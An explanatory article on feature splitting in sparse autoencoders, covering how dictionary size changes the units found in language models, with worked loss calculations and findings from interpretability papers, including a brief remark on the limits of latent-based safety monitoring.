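# Feature splitting and whether neural networks have concepts at a definite level of detail

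## How researchers look for concepts inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes, and how, from the numbers inside it. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each part matches one concept the first network uses. But a larger dictionary often has several narrower parts where a smaller one has a single part for a topic, an effect called feature splitting.

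The standard example of this effect comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same small language model. The dictionary with 512 units had one unit for base64, a code that writes binary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 units had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The model may have a definite number of base64 concepts that a better tool would find, or the number may depend only on the dictionary size the researchers picked.

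### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each stage it computes a list of numbers for every token, and each of these lists is called an activation. In the layer Bricken and colleagues studied, an activation has 512 numbers, each the output of one neuron. An activation there is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

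Most work in the field assumes that meaning lies in the directions of this space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the general idea as a sum. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. One reason they give for expecting this format is that a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

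This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cautions that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ on which representations count as the same. This difference matters for counting features.

It is also hard to define what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so a mixture of "cat" and "car" qualifies as much as either of them. The second requires a feature to be a property that people understand, which excludes anything a network has found and people have not. The third, which they used, defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. A feature, then, is a property that the network itself is thought to represent,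 while a concept is a category that people use and can name, and the two need not match.

### Why single neurons are not enough

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

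The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and the feature directions overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in toy networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often present, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

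Superposition suits features that seldom occur together. For example, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three feature directions in a plane at 120° to one another. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, and the recovery is exact. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with none of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

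Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models that they had forced to activate a single neuron at a time, and they explain why with a calculation. They consider one neuron that either fires or stays off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, which gives a lower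 loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Bricken and colleagues gave up on building language models with monosemantic neurons and turned to decomposing the activations of trained models.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

a list of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. Each number belongs to one latent, the SAE's unit, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

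$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the sum, in proportion to how strongly the latent fires. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. In the original design, $S$ is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latents' activation values, whereas L0 is the number of active latents. Training uses no labels, and in the standard design it does not depend on what the network does with the activation afterwards.

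Here is one reconstruction by hand. Let the activation be $x = (3, 4)$, and let the dictionary have three latents with decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and no decoder bias. Let the encoder weights be $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 0.5)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with biases 0, 0 and −0.5. The encoder computes

- latent 1: 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0;
- latent 2: −3 + 2 = −1, which also becomes 0;
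- latent 3: 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5.

One latent is active, so L0 is 1. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), and the squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 4.5 and the loss is 4.75.

A different encoder could have switched on the first two latents instead, with values 3 and 4. This would reconstruct $x$ perfectly, but the loss would be 7. The penalty therefore favours one latent that fits this particular combination over two that fit its parts, although $x$ itself doesn't determine which description to use. L1 also pulls activation values below their proper size, a known side effect that researchers call shrinkage. In this example, the third latent would rebuild $x$ exactly if it fired at 5, but the loss would rise from 4.75 to 5.

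### What the researcher chooses

Before training, the researcher chooses the dictionary size and, directly or indirectly, the sparsity level. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 latents to 131,072. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

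- ReLU with L1 sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest, so the researcher reaches a given sparsity only by adjusting $\lambda$.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs can use more latents than others.
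- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, sets it to zero otherwise, and penalises L0 itself.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which works with BatchTopK and JumpReLU, argues that an incorrect sparsity setting (L0) leads to incorrect features.

Researchers cannot choose a dictionary's size by minimizing reconstruction error. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. As the dictionaries grew from 768 latents to 98,304, the error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation, use one at a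 time, and reconstruct perfectly without having found any structure. Bricken and colleagues hoped to use information theory to identify the best dictionary as the one that gave the shortest total description. But description length did not track how interpretable the latents were, so they relied instead on a mix of manual inspection and rougher indicators.

A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate how many latents are in use, because some die during training and never fire again. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest dictionary, which used them. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with that dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

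### How a latent gets its name

A trained latent consists of a direction and a rule for firing, but researchers still have to work out what it stands for. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this, collecting the inputs on which the latent fires most strongly or listing the output words that it makes more likely.

People cannot explain millions of latents by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that uses a language model instead. They record where each latent activates across 10 million tokens of text, then show the model 40 short snippets with the activating tokens marked and ask for a short explanation. To score the explanation, they give it to a language model with other snippets and test whether the model can identify which ones activate the latent.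 They estimate that the explanations cost about $200 per million latents.

The choice of snippets affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the explanations were often specific and accurate for those examples but missed much else that the latent responded to. When they sampled evenly across all strengths, some explanations were too broad to mean much. The level of detail in a label therefore depends partly on the labelling procedure, not only on the dictionary. A label that is too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" scored highly. They warn that such failures get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

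Still, the labels are far from arbitrary. One member of Bricken and colleagues' team rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The sample was small, with one rater and 162 units, but the gap is wide. One latent in their dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises to 98% when the latent fires strongly and falls to 25% when it barely fires. Switching the latent off also made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

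### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier on the activations to tell them apart. The classifier compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold, so its weights also define a direction. But the researcher fixes the level of detail in advance by choosing the concept, so a probe trained for base64 as a single concept gives a single direction.

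A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that probes can read many properties even from networks with random weights. A probe can also fail when the information is present. In their simplest example, two features share a single dimension with opposite signs. No linear probe recovers more than half the variance of either feature, but a probe with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when both features are rare.

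Researchers can also use probes to check a dictionary. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, Gao and colleagues looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. They concede that the test rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues state what a fully successful decomposition would have to deliver. They call a set of units canonical if it is

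- unique, so that there are no alternative versions of the set;
- complete, so that it contains all the features that are needed;
- atomic, so that no unit divides into smaller ones.

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured something similar. They proposed that there is an idealised set of "true features" that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that small dictionaries summarise this set more coarsely. If so, the single base64 feature combines several true features, and the exact dictionary size matters less than it seems to. They took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

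Whether canonical units exist matters to anyone who wants to find out what a model represents, including information missing from its output. If they exist, a dictionary could serve as an inventory of the model's concepts. The lack of a latent for some fact or distinction would be evidence that the model does not represent it, and a safety team could monitor a single latent and rely on its inactivity as a sign that the concept is not in use. If they don't exist, a missing latent may mean only that the dictionary was too small, and an inactive one may mean that a narrower latent fired in its place. Two equally careful teams could then produce different lists of what the same model represents.

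## How one unit becomes many as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues found feature splitting while investigating what looked like a fault in their method. They had trained their dictionaries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer (transformers are the standard design for language models). In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, they noticed that a base64 latent stayed off for some base64 strings, and that two other latents also fired on base64. To find out why there were three, they compared them with the single base64 latent in the 512-latent dictionary.

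### Base64 strings and the word "the"

The single latent seems to fire on every token of a base64 string, and the three latents in the larger dictionary together cover about the same tokens. One of them responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. Both make largely the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less. Bricken and colleagues think this comes from the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens and joins neighbouring digits into one token. After a lone digit, the next token will therefore not be a digit, even if the string is otherwise random.

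The remaining latent followed no obvious rule. The token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces in a row, activates it strongly, and this gave the researchers a clue. When they decoded the strings that most activated each latent, they found readable text for this latent and none for the other two. They hadn't been looking for a difference between base64 that encodes text and base64 that encodes other data, so their expectations probably don't explain this split.

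The other main example is the word "the" in technical writing. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fires mainly on "the" in mathematical prose and makes general nouns such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The 16,384-latent dictionary has separate latents for different subjects. The one for machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, the one for algebra and topology does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory does so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The larger dictionaries also have separate latents for "the" and "a", since slightly different nouns follow the two words.

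The subject-specific latents promote different words, even though SAE training does not use the model's predictions. At least some splits therefore follow distinctions that affect the model's output.

Bricken and colleagues traced how latents in one dictionary relate to those in another by comparing their activations. For each pair, they measured how similar the two latents' activation values were on the tokens where the first was active, then did the same for the tokens where the second was active. They kept the higher score and linked the pair if it exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph small enough to read. A latent in the larger dictionary can be linked to several in the smaller one, so latents both split and merge between sizes, and the two dictionaries are not simply the upper and lower levels of one classification.

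Splitting also explained some latents that had seemed pointless. Many latents in the small dictionary fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, even though a model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using its neurons. Larger dictionaries had many "P" latents, each for a different context and with a different effect on the next token. The researchers concluded that the model had never had a general "P" feature, and that the small dictionary had merged many specific ones.

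### The "true features" conjecture

Bricken and colleagues also mapped the latents from three dictionaries using UMAP, an algorithm that reduces many dimensions to two while keeping close neighbours together. Base64 latents from the different dictionaries formed one tight cluster, and Arabic-script latents formed another. This means that related latents have decoder directions with small angles between them.

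They proposed that these clusters exist in the model itself. For example, several features might each respond to a full stop in a different context. In most of these contexts, the next token is likely to begin with a space and a capital letter, so the features all need to produce similar neuron activity, and the model stores them in nearly the same direction. A dictionary with few latents uses one latent for the whole cluster, while a larger dictionary separates its members.

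This is why they conjecture that there are "true features" that an unlimited dictionary would return. If they are right, researchers can study a topic coarsely first and in detail later. The conjecture also implies that splitting stops once every member of every cluster has its own latent. They did not observe this in any of the dictionaries they studied.

### Why a split lowers the loss

A simplified case shows why SAE training favours splits. The arithmetic is an illustration, not a result from any of the papers. Suppose that a concept has $k$ equally common sub-cases, and that the activation for sub-case $i$ is

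$$x_i = p + a\,c_i.$$

Here $p$ is the part that all sub-cases share, $c_i$ is the part specific to sub-case $i$, and $a$ is the strength of the specific part. The vectors $p, c_1, \dots, c_k$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The decoder has no bias, and no other concept is present.

If the dictionary has only one latent for the concept, the best it can do is return the average of the sub-cases, $p + \tfrac{a}{k}\sum_j c_j$. The squared error is then

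$$a^2\left[\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^2 + \tfrac{k-1}{k^2}\right] = a^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right).$$

With $k$ latents, one for each sub-case, the error is zero, and each input still activates only one latent. For $k = 3$ and $a = 0.3$, splitting reduces the error from 0.06 to 0 without increasing L0. The cosine between two of the new directions is $1/(1 + a^2) = 1/1.09 \approx 0.92$, so they are close together, like the latents in the UMAP clusters.

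An L1 penalty reduces the gain from splitting but does not remove it. If decoder directions have length 1, splitting raises the activation needed for full reconstruction from $\sqrt{1.03} \approx 1.015$ to $\sqrt{1.09} \approx 1.044$. At $\lambda = 1$ the extra penalty is about 0.029, so the split still lowers the loss by about 0.031. In this example the gain stays positive for every $\lambda$ small enough for the single latent to fire.

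A dictionary can also have more than one latent for the concept but fewer than $k$. If $n$ latents divide the sub-cases among them, with one active at a time, the error is $a^2(1 - n/k)$, regardless of which sub-cases share a latent. This suggests one way latents could merge as well as split. With six sub-cases, for example, a dictionary with two latents might group them as 1–3 and 4–6, and a dictionary with three might group them as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The latent for 3–4 then has two parents, the latents for 1–3 and 4–6, even though both groupings have the lowest error possible for their number of latents.

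Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so the gain from a split also depends on how often the concept occurs. If its frequency is $q$, each extra latent lowers the average error by $q\,a^2/k$, which is the frequency of one sub-case times the squared strength of the distinction. Compare two concepts with three sub-cases each:

- A common concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens, and its sub-cases differ only slightly, with $a = 0.3$. An extra latent saves 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.00003.
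- A rare concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and its sub-cases differ sharply, with $a = 1$ and a cosine of only 0.5 between them. An extra latent saves 0.00001 × 0.33, or about 0.0000033.

The common concept gains nine times as much from another latent, so it splits first. A dictionary can therefore have several near-duplicate latents for a frequent topic but only one latent covering quite different kinds of a rare topic. The number of latents for a topic is a poor measure of how finely the model distinguishes things within that topic.

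Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, state the general problem as one of dividing a budget. An SAE has $N$ latents to distribute among features, and the best distribution minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$ and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents. If every feature is simply on or off, a second latent for the same feature achieves nothing. The best plan is then to give one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, and a larger dictionary works its way down to rarer ones. But if the loss on a common feature keeps falling as it receives more latents, that feature can take latents that would otherwise go to rare features. Michaud and colleagues are mainly concerned with features that vary continuously along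 several dimensions, and they leave open whether SAEs trained on real networks behave this way. Their model also assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy subspaces at right angles, which they acknowledge is not true in practice.

### Frequency and size in a large model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, each with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, but the share of dead latents rose steeply with size. The full report, which the team reissued as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), traces a San Francisco latent across all three.

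| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents (calculated) | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million | 11 |

The number of San Francisco latents grew roughly in step with the number of live latents, but one example isn't enough to establish a general pattern. Not all of the new latents came from splits, since a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

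The researchers then asked which concepts had a latent of their own. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater judged whether the explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. Chemical elements that often appear in the training text nearly always had a latent, while those that rarely appear did not. The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

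The frequency a concept needed to get its own latent was similar for elements, cities, animals and foods, as we would expect from the worked example if the distinctions within each category are about equally strong. This frequency fell as the dictionaries grew. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. The researchers expect that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

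These measurements have some weaknesses. The team counted a concept by searching for its name between two spaces, which overcounts concepts whose names have other meanings, such as "lead". The SAEs' training text was also very similar to Claude's, so it is unclear whether a latent depends on how often the concept appears in the SAEs' training text or in Claude's.

Because of the frequency threshold, a missing latent is only weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in its largest dictionary. The paper suggests that larger dictionaries might contain the rest. It also points out that a dictionary can represent a concept without a dedicated latent. For example, a latent for large cities that are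 not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

Splitting also occurs outside language models. *Med-SegLens* (2026) trained SAEs on a network that outlines structures in medical images, with expansion factors (the ratio of latents to entries in the activation) of 8, 16 and 32. The smallest dictionaries had broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the largest had more splitting and a much higher share of dead latents. The researchers chose a factor of 16 as the best compromise. That choice was about usefulness and doesn't show how many distinctions the network makes.

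### Whether splitting ever stops

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture depends on what happens when the dictionary's size is unlimited. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies this mathematically for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, whose activations can take any non-negative values because no encoder constrains them.

Suppose that a dictionary represents a hierarchy with one latent for "dog" and another for "labrador", and that the labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does. Dorrell proves that some small change to this dictionary will lower the loss unless the two latents have identical directions. Splitting removes the problem by replacing the dog latent with one latent for each kind of dog, only one of which fires at a time.

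The same pressure appears in the worked example, where each activation consists of a shared part $p$ and a specific part $c_i$. A dictionary with one latent for each of these parts would reconstruct every input perfectly, but two latents would be active each time, and with $a = 0.3$ their values would sum to 1.3. In a split dictionary, which has a single latent for each sub-case, the total would be 1.044. Training therefore favors the split dictionary over the one that matches how the data were made. Dorrell argues from this that feature splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, because the method would split a hierarchy anyway.

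He also finds that splitting can continue until every data point has its own latent. If an input activates two latents that point in different directions, as the activation (3, 4) did in the earlier reconstruction by hand, a new latent aligned with the input can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. As long as adding latents carries no penalty, this replacement is always an improvement. A dictionary with one latent for every activation, the extreme case that Gao and colleagues had warned about, is therefore an optimal solution.

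An optimal dictionary does not always need so many latents. All inputs that lie on one ray from the decoder bias can share a latent, and inputs very close to the bias need none. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on cross-shaped data in two dimensions, only four became active, one for each arm. Splitting can therefore end, but the end point depends on the geometry of the data and on $\lambda$. This is a serious difficulty for the "true features" conjecture. An unlimited dictionary would return a definite set of directions, but the result does not establish that those directions are the model's concepts. In a language model, the set could be enormous because the same word produces slightly different activations in different contexts.

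Actual SAEs have encoders and finite training, so they may not reach this ideal. Dorrell tested one trained on GPT-2 small against the conditions an optimal dictionary must meet under his theory. Among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million pairs, he found no pair that violated them on the kind of text used in training, but he did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

Some evidence suggests, however, that the number of features can stop growing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The researchers trained small networks on artificial tasks that limit how many meaningful features there can be, then varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the width of the hidden layer. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary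 grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing at every size tested, while a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. This is encouraging, but the researchers could tell that the growth at 0.01 was spurious only because they knew roughly how many features to expect. There is no such estimate for a language model, so the penalty can't be checked in the same way.

Splitting can also occur when the data has no finer structure to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who took data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The only structure in the data was which cloud a point came from. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so overfitting to a small sample cannot explain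 the result.

The same researchers found a comparable pattern in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. A property of word position with only two values was spread over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts, the sets barely overlapped, and the prompts in a set had no recognisable theme. Showing that such latents are separate features would require intervening on them and finding that they play different roles in the model. Shi and colleagues found no study that had done this for these latents. There is better evidence that the subject-specific versions of "the" are separate features, because Bricken and colleagues identified the different words that each one promotes.

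### Broad and narrow units without an autoencoder

If sparse training can produce splits by itself, evidence from a different method is useful. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) factorise a matrix of neuron activations $A$, with one column per token, into an approximate product $ZY$. Each column of $Z$ is a unit made of a small group of neurons, and the non-negative matrix $Y$ gives the weight of each unit in each token's activations.

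They then factorise $Z$ itself into fewer units, and repeat the step. Each step combines narrow units into broader ones, the opposite of splitting. When they applied this to GPT-2 small on sentences about dates and times, with 400, 200, 100 and finally 50 units, units for particular days merged into broader ones for the weekend and for days of the week in general.

The units for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each also has some neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues tested these groups in GPT-2 large by amplifying them after the prompt "I think that". Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names, by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score, by between 0.5 and 4.5, and lowered 40 of the 42 scores for other days. This closely matches the worked example, where the core neurons correspond to the shared part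 $p$ and the exclusive neurons to the specific parts $c_i$. The shared structure affects the model's output, and it was found without an SAE.

A broader test gave weaker results. The researchers collected 873 sentences about the parts and members of 50 everyday things, such as the tyres of a car, and extracted broad units and their narrower sub-units. They amplified each unit separately and recorded which tokens became more likely. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens promoted by a broad unit included 46% of those promoted by its sub-units, compared with 5% when units were paired at random. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 37% and 0%. Sub-units of the same broad unit had almost no promoted tokens in common, so they seem to specialise.

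Shafran and colleagues conclude that feature splitting reflects how models combine neurons, and is not necessarily a by-product of SAE training. The weekday experiment supports this well. In the broader test, however, more than half of the sub-units' promoted tokens were missing from the broad unit's list. The sentences in that test also came from a database of part–whole relations, so the data were already hierarchical. The researchers chose how many units to extract at each level, so factorisation does not show how many concepts the model has either.

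## How larger dictionaries fuse separate concepts and add new ones

Besides splitting concepts, a larger dictionary can combine ones that a smaller dictionary kept separate, an effect called composition. Composition is easy to confuse with splitting, because a compound latent for "blue square" looks just like a narrower version of a latent for "square".

### Coloured shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so every coloured shape activates two latents. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so every coloured shape activates one. In general, if objects have $m$ attributes with $v$ possible values each, a dictionary needs $m \cdot v$ latents to represent each value separately, with $m$ active at a time, or $v^m$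 latents to represent each combination, with one active at a time. For four attributes with ten values each, that is 40 latents compared with 10,000.

The nine compounds carry no more information than the six separate latents, but they incur a lower L1 penalty. Let the directions for blue and square, $b$ and $s$, have length 1 and be at right angles, and let the activation for a blue square be $b + s$. Two separate latents reconstruct it with values of 1 each, for an L1 total of 2. A compound latent with direction $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it with a single value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the lower penalty favours the compound. With $m$ attributes the totals are $m$ and $\sqrt{m}$, so the compound's advantage grows with $m$.

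This calculation doesn't require colour and shape to be correlated. It holds even if all nine combinations are equally common, because the penalty applies to each input separately and every input has both a colour and a shape. A correlation would only reduce the number of compounds needed to cover most inputs. Dictionary size matters more, because six compounds would leave three of the nine combinations without a latent. A dictionary of six therefore does better with separate latents unless $\lambda$ is large.

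A ReLU encoder can also compute the activations of the compound latents. If the encoder weights for "blue square" are twice its decoder direction and the bias is $-\sqrt{2}$, a blue square gives $2\sqrt{2} - \sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$, the correct activation. A blue circle gives $\sqrt{2} - \sqrt{2} = 0$, and a red circle gives a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero. This is exact only if every colour and shape has the same strength.

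A similar test can be run on language. If a dictionary has separate latents for objects and their properties, the latents for "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" is added before it. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put nouns into a fixed sentence, added up to five adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. In artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the expected latents. On 200 natural sequences, the active latents differed substantially from those expected, because compatible adjectives switched off latents that had been active for the noun alone. Compound latents would cause this, but so would a language model that represents "shovel" differently after "yellow". A TopK dictionary would fail the test in any case, since a new latent can become active only if another drops out.

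### Two readings of splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the narrowest latents are the real features and the broad ones are summaries. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, proposes nearly the reverse. Suppose a model has separate features for the word "the", for mathematical prose and for physics writing. A dictionary with one latent for "the" in mathematics and another for "the" in physics can activate one latent where it would otherwise activate two. A larger dictionary can add longer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose about topology. The latents then become more specific as the dictionary grows, as Bricken and colleagues observed, even though the model's own features are few and general. If the combined latents cover every context in which "the" occurs, the dictionary no longer needs a latent for the word alone.

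Till also argues that compounds can crowd out rare features. He imagines a model with two common features that often occur together and one rare feature, and a dictionary with three latents. Two latents represent the common features, and the third can represent either their combination or the rare feature. For example, suppose all three features have strength 1 and directions at right angles, and $\lambda = 0.1$. After allowing for shrinkage, a latent for the combination lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the two common features occur together, while a latent for the rare feature lowers it by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The combination therefore gets the third latent if it occurs more than about 16 times as often as the rare feature. That is a modest ratio in text, where word frequencies differ by factors of many thousands. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the ratio rises to about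 170, but the weaker penalty also makes the latents less sparse and possibly less interpretable. Till doubts that any value of $\lambda$ avoids both problems.

Both readings explain why related latents have similar directions. On Bricken and colleagues' reading, the model stores similar features close together, while on Till's, the compounds share a component. Till suggests checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of a direction for "the" and one for mathematical prose. A positive result would not settle the question, because any group of similar directions can be written as a shared part plus differences. The evidence for Till's reading would be stronger if the same differences appeared in other groups. If mathematics and physics are separate features, changing the context from mathematics to physics should shift the directions for "the" and "a" by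 about the same vector. There is no particular reason to expect this if the narrow latents are basic.

Interventions on the model can also help. In Shafran and colleagues' weekday experiment, both the shared neurons and the day-specific ones affected the output, so neither part is merely a product of the dictionary, at least for weekdays. By contrast, Shi and colleagues describe a case where a standard SAE assigned 593 latents to a cluster around a single direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations assigned two. If the model relied on hundreds of distinctions there, we would expect the second SAE to keep more of them.

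*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested Till's argument on data with known features. Each input combined one feature from each of two pairs, chosen independently, and a small network compressed all four features into two dimensions. When the features' strengths varied independently, SAEs trained on the network's activations almost always learned the four combinations. Even when three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs did not reliably recover the original features.

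Readers of the post objected that the activations did not single out those original features. The network had stored the two features of each set in opposite directions, so the data filled a square, which its diagonals describe as well as its axes do. Anders accepted the criticism for a simpler dataset, in which both features in an input had the same strength, and agreed that the SAEs there had not really learned compounds. Two sets of two features are also a special case because they have as many combinations as features. Two sets of $n$ features have $n^2$ combinations but only $2n$ features, so each combination is relatively rare for larger $n$, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the individual features.

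The readings also differ on what should happen in very large dictionaries. If the narrowest latents are the real features, the broad ones should disappear as the dictionary grows. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) instead predict that broad latents will survive or return, and that compound latents will appear mainly in small dictionaries. They compare a dictionary to a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree" to save space, but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own. Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are sparse sums of atomic features and certain other conditions hold, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common.

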